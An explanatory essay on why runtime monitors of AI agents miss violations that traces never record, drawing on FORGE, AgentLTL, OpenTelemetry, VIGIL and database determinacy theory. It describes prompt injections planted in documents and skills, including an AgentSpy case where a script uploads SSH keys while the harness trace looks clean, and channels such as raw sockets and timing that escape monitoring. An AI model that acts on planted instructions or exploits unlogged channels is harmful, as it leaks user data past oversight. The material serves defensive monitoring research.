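# Violations that agent traces cannot show because the relevant state was never logged

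## How an agent's run becomes facts that rules can query

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools and reading their results. Given a task in ordinary language, it may open files, search the web, run code or send email, choosing each step based on the text it has so far. A run usually leaves a stored record called a trace. The people responsible for the agent can check the trace against a policy, which is a set of rules about what the agent must or must not do. Behaviour that breaks the policy is a violation, whether it results from a successful attack, an honest mistake or misbehaviour by the model.

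Such a check works on the trace, which never records the whole run. For example, an agent may run a script that deletes a file, while the trace records only the command and the printed output. There is then no fact about the deletion for a rule to match. How much is missing depends on what the trace records and in what form.

A language model only takes in text and puts out text, so the program around it, the harness, carries out its actions. The harness builds the model's input, which normally starts with a system prompt (the developer's or operator's instructions) and a description of the available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is the tool's name plus arguments in a fixed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool, adds the output to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without a tool call. The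 harness usually writes the trace, because everything that passes between the model and its tools goes through it. Some calls also have side effects, which are changes beyond the returned output, such as sending an email or deleting a database row.

### One short run, row by row

A very short run appears among the examples in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. (OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation.) A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a tool named get_weather, the tool returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model passes this on. In relational form, where each fact is one row and the word before the bracket names the table, the run could look like this:

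```
Message(m1, person, "Weather in Paris?").
ToolCall(c1, get_weather, "location=Paris").
ToolResult(r1, c1, "rainy, 57°F").
Message(m2, agent, "Rainy in Paris, 57°F").

DependsOn(c1, m1).
DependsOn(r1, c1).
DependsOn(m2, m1).
DependsOn(m2, c1).
DependsOn(m2, r1).
```

The labels m1, c1, r1 and m2 let one row refer to another, so the row for the result r1 can include the label of the call it answers, c1. The DependsOn rows link each event to the earlier events that may have shaped it. The model had the whole conversation in its input when it wrote m2, so m2 depends on m1, c1 and r1.

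The list of tables, here Message, ToolCall, ToolResult and DependsOn, is the trace schema. It determines which questions we can answer from the trace. With these tables, we can check whether the agent called a tool before it answered, but not whether the tool took longer than a minute, because no table has a column for time.

### Datalog, and a rule that blocks a leak

Datalog is a logical query language in which rules derive new facts from stored ones. It came out of database research, and security engineers have long used it to decide who may access what. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents. Their runtime monitor, FORGE, checks each action an agent attempts against a Datalog policy and blocks any that the policy forbids. They treat the model as a black box that might attempt anything, so they don't need to explain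 why it chose a given action.

Their case for rules over a whole history, instead of over single calls, starts from an ordinary email. A call to send_email is harmless if the body rests on a public document. The same call is a leak if the agent has just read a confidential file and is following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. Nothing in the tool's name tells the two apart. The running example in the paper has seven events:

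- **v0**: a system message configures the agent.
- **v1**: the user asks for a summary of a vendor's document.
- **v2**: the agent calls read_file on that document.
- **v3**: the file system returns the document, which contains a planted instruction.
- **v4**: the agent calls read_file on a sensitive internal file.
- **v5**: the file system returns the sensitive contents.
- **v6**: the agent attempts to email an outside recipient.

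FORGE stores these events as nodes in a graph and draws an edge from an earlier event to a later one that may depend on it. The edges follow a "happens-before" order, which has three sources. Events from the same entity (an agent, a user, a tool) are ordered as that entity produced them. A message comes before whatever its recipient does after receiving it. A tool call comes before its result, and the result before anything that uses it. Two events with no path between them count as concurrent. This matters when several agents work at the same time, because one event can then precede another in the log without having influenced it.

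The edges stand for possible influence. FORGE cannot determine which parts of its input a model used, so it links each new message from the model to every message in the history that the model received. Extra edges make the policy stricter than necessary, but a missing edge is worse because the policy then cannot account for that part of the run. By convention, FORGE also links each new message from a user to the latest message in that user's view of the conversation, although the agent's reply did not mechanically produce the user's message.

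When the agent attempts v6, FORGE assembles a finite set of facts about the situation at that moment. The facts fall into three kinds.

- **Event facts** describe what happened or is about to happen, for example ExternalSend(v6).
- **Provenance facts** describe the edges of the graph, for example DependsOn(v6, v3).
- **Domain facts** describe the surrounding system: how the organisation classifies its files, which roles its users have, who has approved what.

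Domain facts have to come from somewhere other than the agent's conversation. Reading a file does not reveal that the company regards it as confidential; somebody must have classified it. For the example, the relevant facts are that v6 is an external send, that v3 is untrusted input, that v5 is sensitive input, and that v6 depends on both v3 and v5. The policy has five rules, given here with the variables renamed:

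```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The sign ":-" reads as "if" and the comma as "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on something tainted. HasSecret spreads in the same way from sensitive input. The last rule denies an external send that has both labels. The engine applies the rules until nothing new follows:

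1. UntrustedInput(v3) is a stored fact, so Tainted(v3) holds.
2. SensitiveInput(v5) is a stored fact, so HasSecret(v5) holds.
3. v6 depends on v3, and v3 is tainted, so Tainted(v6) holds.
4. v6 depends on v5, and v5 has the secret label, so HasSecret(v6) holds.
5. v6 is an external send with both labels, so Deny(v6) holds, and FORGE blocks the email.

If the agent had never opened the internal file, steps 2 and 4 would have had no input and the email would have gone out.

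The second and fourth rules are recursive because each uses the relation it defines. Recursion lets a label pass along a chain of any length, whereas a query without recursion would have to fix the length in advance. If the graph held only the immediate links, from v3 to v4, v4 to v5 and v5 to v6, the taint would still reach v4, v5 and v6 in turn, and the rules would still derive the denial.

A policy can also contain rules that derive Allow. If the engine derives Deny, FORGE blocks the action even if the engine also derives Allow. If it derives only Allow, the action goes ahead, and if it derives neither, FORGE applies the operator's default. Evaluating FORGE's form of Datalog on a finite set of facts always ends and always gives the same answer, which is useful because FORGE must reach a verdict before an action such as sending an email goes ahead.

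Palumbo and colleagues tested this policy on an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, with a planted instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. When the only protection was a prompt warning against such leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the Datalog policy in force, it sent them in none of five trials and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials are few, but once the right facts are in place, the rules derive the block from them regardless of how the model responds to a warning.

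### What a missing fact means

Datalog uses the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact that is neither stored nor derivable as false. Travellers make the same assumption when they see no 3:15 train on a railway timetable and conclude that there isn't one.

The convention gives meaning to the word "not" in a rule. One example from Palumbo and colleagues denies a call to a protected service when the facts contain no approval for it:

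```
Deny(x) :- ProtectedAPICall(x), not HasApproval(x).
```

Another comes from their tests on a simulated airline help desk, where a rule denies any booking that includes baggage unless the user asked for bags. In both rules, the engine treats a fact as false if it cannot find it. To keep this well defined, FORGE requires stratified negation, which means the rules must fall into layers so that the engine finishes computing a relation before checking whether a fact is absent from it.

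The assumption also affects positive conditions. If a manager approves a call by telephone and nobody enters the approval, HasApproval is false and FORGE blocks a legitimate call. If nobody has labelled v3 as untrusted input, UntrustedInput(v3) is false, the taint never starts, and the email in the example goes out. Datalog has no third value for "unknown", so the engine cannot distinguish an event that never happened from one that happened but was never recorded.

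### The guarantee and its two conditions

FORGE's guarantee is that an action never runs if the policy yields a denial for it. Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for it:

- **Complete mediation**: every action that the policy is about reaches the monitor before it takes effect.
- **Faithful observation**: the facts given to the policy truly describe the relevant events, dependencies, actions and identities.

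Both conditions depend on instrumentation, which is code added to a system to record, and in this case also intercept, more of what happens. FORGE wraps the functions that hand over tool calls for execution in agent frameworks such as LangChain, Langroid and Google's Agent Development Kit. It also wraps the functions that send web requests in two widely used Python libraries, httpx and requests, so that a tool that contacts a website directly still has to pass the monitor. At each wrapped function, FORGE records the event, links it to its predecessors and, if the event is an action, holds it until the verdict arrives.

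The monitor misses code that writes to a raw network socket without going through either web library, and code that communicates directly through a program's standard input and output. "FORGE makes no guarantees about uninstrumented behavior," the authors write, and covering another channel requires instrumenting the library or method behind it. They also note that if a wrapped function starts several tasks at once and those tasks send messages of their own, FORGE may reach its verdict on an incomplete graph.

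The tests include a small example of an unmediated channel. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in tool outputs, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs against an agent whose only defence was repeating the user's request. Adding a FORGE policy cut this to 0.9%, or 0.2% excluding attacks whose tool calls FORGE had stopped entirely. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished from 83.7% to 62.5%. The attacks in the 0.2% worked through the agent's final text reply, which FORGE did not mediate in this set-up.

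The two conditions do not cover the quality of the policy itself. If its author left out a necessary condition, FORGE will enforce the wrong rule as written, and Palumbo and colleagues treat writing a correct policy as a separate duty. A badly written rule and a missing fact need different repairs. Suppose an agent posts confidential text to a public web form and the call is in the facts, but the policy's author thought only of email when defining ExternalSend. A better rule would catch the post using the same facts. If the text instead left through a raw socket that nobody had instrumented, the facts may contain no row for any rule to use.

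### What working trace formats keep

FORGE builds its facts for the purpose of enforcement. Other formats keep less. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check whether agents follow prescribed procedures, and write their rules in a temporal logic, a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually". One of their rules requires that a citation eventually follow every search. In their description of an agent, the model at step *i* produces a thought θᵢ and proposes a tool name nᵢ with arguments aᵢ, and the environment returns a result rᵢ. The trace keeps the step as

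cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i),

that is, name, arguments, result and position. The weather run shrinks to a single row, (get_weather, "location=Paris", "rainy, 57°F", 0). The tuple has no slot for the thought. A separate metrics record holds totals such as the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and of tool calls.

These four columns support a good deal. Elkoussy and Perez can test whether the agent called its tools in the right order, how often it called each one, and whether the arguments match values from the prompt or from earlier results. They can also compare the final answer with the trace and require that every file path, identifier and number in the answer turn up in some tool's output, which exposes an agent that answered from memory without looking anything up. Some of their rules work only after the fact: nobody can say that a search will never lead to a citation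 until the run is over. The format has order but no dependency edges, so a rule can establish that one call came after another, and has to compare their contents to connect them. (Elkoussy and Perez use "harness" in a narrower sense, for the layer that enforces such rules during a run.)

OpenTelemetry's conventions matter more in practice, because commercial products send their telemetry in this form. They describe a run as a tree of spans, each of which records one timed operation, such as a model request or a tool execution. Spans carry named attributes, each with a requirement level. An "Opt-In" attribute is recorded only if someone turns it on.

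| What a span can hold | Requirement level |
|---|---|
| Kind of operation | Required |
| Type of error | Required if the operation failed |
| Name of the tool | Recommended |
| Identifier of the tool call | Recommended if available |
| Arguments of the tool call | Opt-In |
| Result of the tool call | Opt-In |
| Messages to and from the model | Opt-In |
| System instructions | Opt-In |
| Definitions of the available tools | Opt-In |

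Under the defaults, the weather run would leave spans showing that the agent made two requests to a model and executed a tool, probably with the name get_weather attached, but the spans would not include "Paris" or "rainy". OpenTelemetry sensibly omits this content by default because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, and storing them can be expensive or run into regulation. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. Even when content is switched on, the software that writes the spans may filter or shorten messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also makes system instructions Opt-In.

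The coding assistant VS Code Copilot has one setting that turns on telemetry and another that adds content to it, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. A team that turns on only the first gets model names, token counts and durations, but no prompts or tool arguments.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, semantic-conventions-genai, and no longer maintains the old page (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of the core conventions. As of 21 August 2026, the new repository had no official release, its status was "Development", and content capture was still opt-in. The levels in the table come from the text before the move, so anyone who builds on them should check them against the new repository.

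### What such schemas commonly leave out

A trace of messages, tool calls and results usually has no field for several things a policy might cover, even with every optional field switched on. Other such things have a field, but it is empty by default.

- What a program did after the agent started it: which files it opened, which further programs it launched, which hosts it contacted.
- What a tool's server did with a request, beyond the result that it sent back.
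- Material that the application fetched and put into the model's input without a tool call.
- The system prompt in force during the run, and any change to it.
- The model's reasoning. AgentLTL's tuple drops it, while the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes a count of the tokens that went into it.
- The real state of the environment, such as which networks the machine could reach and whether a supposed simulation was one.
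- Actions through any channel that nobody instrumented.

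## When no query over the recorded facts can find a violation

A gap in a trace schema matters only if compliance with the policy depends on the missing information. It does if two runs can leave exactly the same facts in the trace even though one violates the policy and the other complies. Any query over the trace returns the same result for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them.

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. Its policy is that the refunds on an order may not add up to more than the price. Order o1 cost 100, a customer asks for 80 back, and the agent refunds 80. The trace holds four rows:

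```
Price(o1, 100).
Message(m1, customer, "Please refund 80 on order o1").
ToolCall(c1, refund, "order=o1, amount=80").
ToolResult(r1, c1, "ok").
```

In run A, the order had no earlier refunds, so the refund total is 80 and the agent followed the policy. In run B, a staff member had already refunded 50 through a web form that does not write to the trace. The total is 130, so the agent broke the policy, though it had no way of knowing. The four rows in the trace are the same in both runs.

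A competent author would write a rule that adds up the refunds on each order and compares the sum with the price. That is the right rule, and it gets 80 both times. (The example assumes that the refund tool does not check the limit itself. If it did, it would have returned an error in run B, and the last row would differ.)

### Why every query fails on such a pair

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give the definitions needed to state this in general. (Cordon is a runtime that holds back an agent's effects until it has checked the task as a whole.) They write H for the full history of a run, which includes every observation, decision, tool call, result, state change, approval and external effect. A mechanism M that enforces a policy sees only a projection of the history, π_M(H). Two histories are indistinguishable to M when their projections are equal:

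H ≡_M H′ if and only if π_M(H) = π_M(H′).

For rules over a trace, the projection is the set of stored facts. The argument then takes three steps.

1. Let H be a history that breaks the policy and H′ one that keeps to it, and let both leave the same facts F.
2. A query is a function of the stored facts. It receives F in both cases, so it returns the same answer in both cases.
3. If the answer is "violation", the query raises a false alarm on H′. If the answer is "no violation", the query misses H.

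The choice of query language makes no difference, because a recursive Datalog query, a temporal logic formula and a thousand-line Python program all compute a function of the recorded facts F.

The converse also holds. If no such pair can occur, the runs that could have left F are either all violations or all permitted, so a query that returns their shared status for each F would be correct, at least in principle. When a check fails and a pair exists, the recorded facts were not enough to decide the question. If no pair exists, the facts were sufficient and the fault lies in the rule or, occasionally, in the rule language. A pair counts only if both runs are possible in the actual system. If the shop had switched off its web form, run B could not happen and the summing rule would be correct.

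A log can record every event and still omit the field that would reveal a violation. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes two executions that have the same sequence of observed events but send different bytes in their messages, with a secret in one set of bytes. It also mentions delays between events, which an attacker can use to encode information.

A blank entry in a trace can show that a step occurred even when its contents were not recorded. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use an observer who sees the propositions p and r but not e. To this observer, the run {p}{e}{r} looks like {p}∅{r}, so the blank reveals that there was a middle step. The run {p}{p,e}{r} looks like {p}{p}{r}, with no sign of e. Most agent traces do not keep such blanks. If the shop numbered all refunds on an order with one counter and the refund tool returned the number,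 the agent's refund in run B would be number 2. An auditor could then see that an earlier refund was missing from the trace, but not its amount.

Under the assumptions in *Alignment Contracts*, a monitor that can only allow or block actions as they happen can enforce a policy exactly when the observations determine whether the policy holds and every violation shows up within some finite stretch of the run. Elkoussy and Perez's rule that a citation must eventually follow every search fails the second condition.

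### Detectors that guess

A language model that reads only the trace can't tell an indistinguishable pair apart any better than a fixed rule can. Such a judge is usually random to some degree, so let p be the probability that it flags the facts F. This probability depends only on F and on the judge's weights and prompt, so it is the same for both runs. If p is 0.9, the judge catches the violation in run B nine times in ten, but it also wrongly flags run A nine times in ten. Using a larger model or a vote among ten judges changes p equally for both runs. This limit doesn't apply to a judge that can also check the payment system, because it has information beyond the trace.

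In practice a detector meets many different traces, and violating runs may leave some of them more often than permitted runs do. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) treats this case for monitors that see one trace at a time. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violating runs that the monitor blocks and the share of permitted runs that it approves. Write P₁ for the distribution of traces from violating runs and P₀ for that from permitted runs. Then

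balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ [P₁(block) − P₀(block)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of traces. If the two distributions coincide, TV is 0 and the monitor can do no better than a coin. Suppose instead that in 30% of the runs with an earlier web refund the customer mentions it ("you already sent me 50"), that no other customer says such a thing, and that the traces are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.65. A monitor reaches it by flagging exactly those messages: it catches 30% of the violations and raises no false alarms. The other 70% stay out of reach. *The Oversight Gap* keeps this ceiling apart from the loss that is the monitor's own fault, meaning signal that was in the trace and that the monitor failed to use.

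Reading the model's internal activations does not help if the agent never observed anything that depends on the fact that decides whether its action is a violation. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves this for pairs of worlds that share the task, the tools and the random seed and differ only in that fact. Until the agent observes something that depends on the fact, its input is the same in both worlds. Its activations are determined by its input and weights, so they and its next action are also the same. By induction, everything a monitor could read has the same distribution in both worlds, so the monitor's AUROC (the probability that it scores a random violating case above a random permitted one) is exactly 0.5.

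Monitors did better, though unevenly, once the agent had seen the fact. Gemma-4 monitoring itself scored 0.96, and a Qwen3.8 model monitoring gpt-oss, another language model, scored 0.86. When gpt-oss monitored itself, it scored 0.78, barely above the placebo's 0.76. *The Agent Knew* concludes from the lemma that the remedy is to fetch the fact before acting.

### What would tell the two refunds apart

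Recording one more fact is enough to tell the two runs apart. If the web form wrote its refunds to the trace, run B's trace would contain a row such as WebRefund(w1, o1, 50) and run A's would not. A rule that adds up both kinds of refund would then total 130 in run B and 80 in run A. For this to work, the schema needs a new table, the form must write to it reliably, and the rule must include it in the sum.

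An earlier lookup by the agent would have done as well, with no change to the schema. Suppose that the agent had first asked for the state of the order:

```
ToolCall(c0, get_order, "order=o1").
ToolResult(r0, c0, "price=100, refunded=50").
```

In run A the result would end in "refunded=0", so the traces would differ in a column that already exists. The agent would also have seen the number and might not have made the mistake. A policy can require this by denying any refund unless a lookup of the same order comes first. Every trace contains the facts for checking that rule, as long as lookups and refunds both go through the harness.

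But the lookup can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the agent checks at 10:00 and finds no refunds, a staff member refunds 50 through the form at 10:01, and the agent refunds 80 at 10:02. The trace matches that of a run in which nobody used the form, so the two runs are another indistinguishable pair. Security researchers call this kind of outdated check a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes it as an agent validating external state and then acting on a stale copy. The review also covers work that found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

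*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the flaw in agents generally. Its monitor uses GPT-4o to check every ordered pair of tools in an environment and label those that could form a risky check followed by a use. An automaton built from these labels watches the sequence of calls. When it detects a risky sequence, the monitor substitutes a single fused tool, which removes the delay for model reasoning between check and use. Together with rewritten prompts, this cut the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

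That is a modest gain, because the method only detects a pattern of calls. It can show that a lookup came before a refund with a gap between them, but not whether anyone changed the balance in between. Combining the two tools shortens the gap, but the gap closes only if the payment system checks the balance and pays the refund in one indivisible step. If that step also returns the new total, the trace records a total that is current at the time of the refund.

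### Can one check a schema against a policy in advance?

It would be convenient to have a program that takes a trace schema and a policy and reports whether the schema is sufficient. Database theorists have studied nearly this question for decades. Their term for a table computed from an underlying database is a view. Imagine a database D that holds everything that happened in a run. The trace is then a set of views V over D, and the policy is a query Q over D. Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, in *Views and Queries*, define V to determine Q when, for all databases D₁ and D₂,

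V(D₁) = V(D₂) implies Q(D₁) = Q(D₂).

In the terms used here, two indistinguishable runs either both break the policy or both comply with it. The paper also defines a rewriting as a query R over the views alone with Q(D) = R(V(D)) for every D, and notes that one exists exactly when V determines Q. This is the database form of the two-way argument above.

R may have to be more complicated than Q. A conjunctive query asks for rows that meet every condition in a list, like the body of one Datalog rule without negation or recursion. Nash and colleagues construct conjunctive views that determine the answer to a conjunctive query, even though adding rows to the views can remove rows from the answer. Adding data to a Datalog program without negation never removes answers, so no such program can compute this query from the views. The check fails because the rule language is too weak, even though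 the recorded facts suffice and the rule's author may be competent.

Gogacz and Marcinkowski (2015), in *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, proved that determinacy is undecidable even when all the views and the query are conjunctive, so no program can give the right answer for every input. The question had been open since 1985, and they describe its history as full of errors and confusion, including a published proof of the opposite that turned out to be wrong. Their theorem allowed infinite databases, while traces are finite, but in 2016 the same two researchers proved that the finite case is undecidable too.

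The problem is no easier for policies with recursion, such as FORGE's taint rules. A narrower question is whether the query's answer can be recovered from the views by a function whose output never shrinks as the views gain facts. This is decidable when the views and the query are both conjunctive. But according to *On monotonic determinacy and rewritability for recursive queries and views* (2020), it is undecidable for recursive Datalog queries over conjunctive views.

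Undecidability rules out a universal checker, but particular schemas can still be analyzed. Two runs that produce the same trace prove a schema insufficient if only one of them contains a violation. Someone who knows the system can often find such a pair by listing the ways the relevant state can change and checking which of them write to the trace. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete method for a restricted case, where each view keeps some columns of some rows of one table and the query uses each table at most once. A harness does something similar when it copies selected fields of selected events. The method reduces the question to a logical formula that a standard solver can check, provided the conditions for selecting rows are simple enough.

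The refund policy is outside this class because it involves a sum, but the class does include a simpler policy, "no single refund above 100". Suppose the full table is Refund(id, order, amount, channel) and the trace keeps only the rows whose channel is the agent. The check fails on any row with an amount above 100 and a different channel, such as (w1, o1, 150, web). The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses that row to build two databases, one with no refunds and one with only this refund. Both produce an empty trace, but only the second breaks the policy. A failed check therefore provides a concrete pair of runs and shows which row should have been recorded.

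An auditor who already holds a finished trace faces an easier problem than the designer of the schema, because the auditor must consider only that trace rather than every trace that might arise. Gogacz and Marcinkowski note that the conjunctive case becomes decidable when the input includes the contents of the views.

### How a missing fact misleads a rule

If the recorded facts are true but incomplete, rules that derive violations without using "not" can miss violations but cannot raise false alarms. Such rules are monotone, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Any violation they derive from the incomplete facts would therefore also follow from the complete set. Benedikt, Kikot and colleagues (2024) recall this property for Datalog without negation in *Monotone Rewritability and the Analysis of Queries, Views, and Rules*.

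With "not" in the rules, errors go in both directions:

| Rule | Missing fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), HasSecret(x) | HasSecret | Missed violation |
| Deny(x) :- ProtectedAPICall(x), not HasApproval(x) | HasApproval | False alarm |
| Deny(x) :- ProtectedAPICall(x), not HasApproval(x) | ProtectedAPICall | Missed violation |
| Allow(x) :- Refund(x), not Disputed(x) | Disputed | Wrong permission |
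| Allow(x) :- Refund(x), HasApproval(x), with denial as the default | HasApproval | Wrong refusal |

The last rule has no "not" in it, but the default adds a negation by refusing whatever the rules don't allow. FORGE leaves that default to the operator, so the same policy on the same incomplete facts can err towards blocking in one company and towards permitting in another. Sums can also err in either direction, because a missing refund makes the total too low and a missing cancellation of an earlier refund makes it too high.

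### Treating silence as "no", or as "unknown"

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks agents against the written rules of the skills they use, where a skill is a package of instructions, scripts and tools. In the main example, an agent estimates the movement of a car's camera from dashcam video, and a later step uses the estimate to mark moving objects. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent skips this step. Each call looks fine on its own, and the only sign of the violation is that the trace contains no validation. VIGIL can catch this only because it deliberately treats a missing fact as something that did not happen in the run. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

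Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the component that collects the trace is complete, and they treat anything that happens inside an opaque script as outside what VIGIL can check. VIGIL would therefore raise a false alarm if a script validated the estimate internally. It would also count a ban on network traffic as satisfied when a script had opened a network connection, because the recorded facts would include no network call.

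VIGIL has a partial safeguard against missing records. A language model drafts the formal policy from the skill's documentation, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run, and VIGIL reports any clause it cannot express in those terms as unsupported. This can reveal kinds of action that the trace never records, but not a single missing instance of an action that it does record, such as a second refund.

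Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, start from the opposite assumption, that logs are normally incomplete. They worked on privacy law for hospitals, where each basic statement about the log can be true, false or unknown. They distinguish four sources of "unknown":

- **Subjective:** the statement needs human judgement, for example whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious.
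- **Future:** the deadline for a required reply has not yet passed.
- **Spatial:** the record exists on another site. The web form's refunds are of this kind.
- **Past:** the log may lack any sign that some earlier moment existed.

Their algorithm takes a log and a policy, replaces each basic statement that the log settles with "true" or "false", leaves the unknown ones unchanged, and simplifies the result. The output is a residual policy, the part of the original that still needs checking. They prove that the algorithm always ends and that any later, fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one. When more information arrives, the auditor runs the algorithm again on the residual policy.

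If a rule requires approval for protected calls, and the log contains the protected call c1 but no information about approvals, a closed-world engine reports a violation. The method of Garg and colleagues instead returns the condition HasApproval(c1), which someone can then check. For the refund, the equivalent condition would be "refunds on o1 outside this trace come to at most 20". This is more useful than "permitted" because it specifies what to look up and the limit.

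How much remains unsettled depends on the policy. Garg and colleagues estimate that, of the 84 clauses on transmitting information in the US health privacy rule HIPAA, a machine could settle every basic statement in 17 and at least 80% of the basic statements in another 24.

The method requires someone to declare which statements the log leaves unknown, and the residual can contain only statements already in the policy. If nobody at the shop remembers the web form, it will appear in neither the declared unknowns nor the residual. The method can also be too cautious. When P is unknown, it leaves "P or not P" as an open condition, even though that is true whatever happened. So a residual does not prove that the facts were insufficient, and proving that still requires the pair of runs.

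*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines three results for checking a policy against an agent's audit record: "comply", "violate" and "undecidable from the record". The third applies when the record omits a field needed to check the policy. The paper also proposes measuring a record by the fraction of policies that can be decided from it. This fraction depends on the list of policies, so it is most useful for comparing two schemas on the same list.

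### Does correlation help?

One could object that hidden events are rarely independent of visible ones, and that a good analyst would use the connection. For example, customers who ask for odd amounts may tend to have had an earlier refund, or one branch of the shop may use the form a lot.

Background knowledge that holds without exception can settle whether a violation occurred, because it rules out one of the two runs. Benedikt and colleagues give a small example. A view V lists the pairs that are in table R or in table S, without showing which. The query checks whether R contains a pair of the form (x, x). V alone is not enough to answer it, because a pair (x, x) in V might come from S. But if every pair (x, x) in S is also in R, then finding one in V shows that R contains it. For the refund, the equivalent would be a guarantee that the form rejects any order the agent can also refund.

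Knowledge that holds only most of the time gives a probability, and good tools now exist for working with probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) extends Datalog policies to facts that are only probable. In its example, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if a was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if b was sensitive.

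If the three facts are independent, the first route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But they may not be independent. The tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that a contains, which would raise the first route to 0.1, and the two routes might never coincide, which would raise the total to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks at 30% would let the file through on the first calculation and stop it on the second. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound on the risk that holds however the facts are correlated. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use an approximation that is fast enough for live monitoring and can only overstate the risk.

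This improves on rounding each probability to yes or no, but it still cannot distinguish two runs with the same recorded facts. The bound covers only facts that someone has stated and assigned a probability. One could use past data to add "with probability 0.02, there was an earlier refund of more than 20 on this order", but run A and run B would both get the same 2%, so any threshold would block both or neither.

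The estimated risk helps an auditor decide where to look. If orders from one branch carry a risk of 20% and the others 1%, an auditor with time for fifty lookups should start with that branch. The auditor still needs the lookups to tell which runs were violations. If an earlier refund left some mark in the trace, such as a remark by the customer, the two traces were not identical, and a better rule or judge may find the difference.

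### Policies that no single run can settle

For some policies, even a complete record of one run is not enough to find a violation. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish these policies from properties of individual runs. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a property of individual runs, because any complete run either contains a read followed by a write or does not. They call a limit on the mean response time over all runs a hyperproperty, because it sorts whole sets of runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Whether a slow run is acceptable under that limit depends on how fast the others were.

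The most important example for security is non-interference, which requires that the actions of users with a high clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance see. For an agent that serves several customers, a similar policy would be that its answers to one customer do not depend on another customer's files. Suppose we have a complete recording of a run in which the agent recommends a price to customer X with customer Y's contract in its input. To find out whether the recommendation depends on the contract, we need to know what the agent would have recommended without it, which is a fact about a different run.

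Clarkson and Schneider give an example that shows how much this differs from ordinary rule-checking. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. It satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted so that it always outputs the secret bit, it breaks the policy, even though each of its runs is also a possible run of the original system.

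FORGE's taint rules replace non-interference with a property that can be checked from one run, whether a leak was possible along the recorded dependencies, but they sometimes block harmless emails. Testing non-interference itself requires more runs, and recording more columns is no substitute. The tester repeats the task with only the secret changed and compares the outputs. If the model's outputs vary randomly, the tester compares their distributions over many repetitions. *The Oversight Gap* points out that this comparison can succeed even when no single trace proves anything, because a leaking system and a sound one may both be able to produce any given trace, but at different rates.

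## A script that did more than the recorded command says

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a citation skill to check a bibliography for invented references. An attacker has added an instruction to the skill's checklist to refresh a metadata cache with the script sync_cache.sh before reporting. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines, to an outside host. It then runs the validation that the task expects, so the agent's work looks normal.

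AgentSpy records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a host. Here is its record beside the harness's trace of the same step:

| Trace from the harness | System calls |
|---|---|
| bash runs scripts/sync_cache.sh, exit code 0 | execve: scripts/sync_cache.sh starts |
| (no entry) | openat: curl opens /home/ubuntu/.ssh/id_rsa |
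| (no entry) | connect: curl contacts drop.example.net, port 443 |

Curl is a standard program for transferring data. An exit code of 0 means only that the script ended without reporting an error. A script of the same name that really refreshed a cache would leave the same row in the trace, so no rule that checks only that trace can distinguish the two scripts.

### Why a shell command reveals so little

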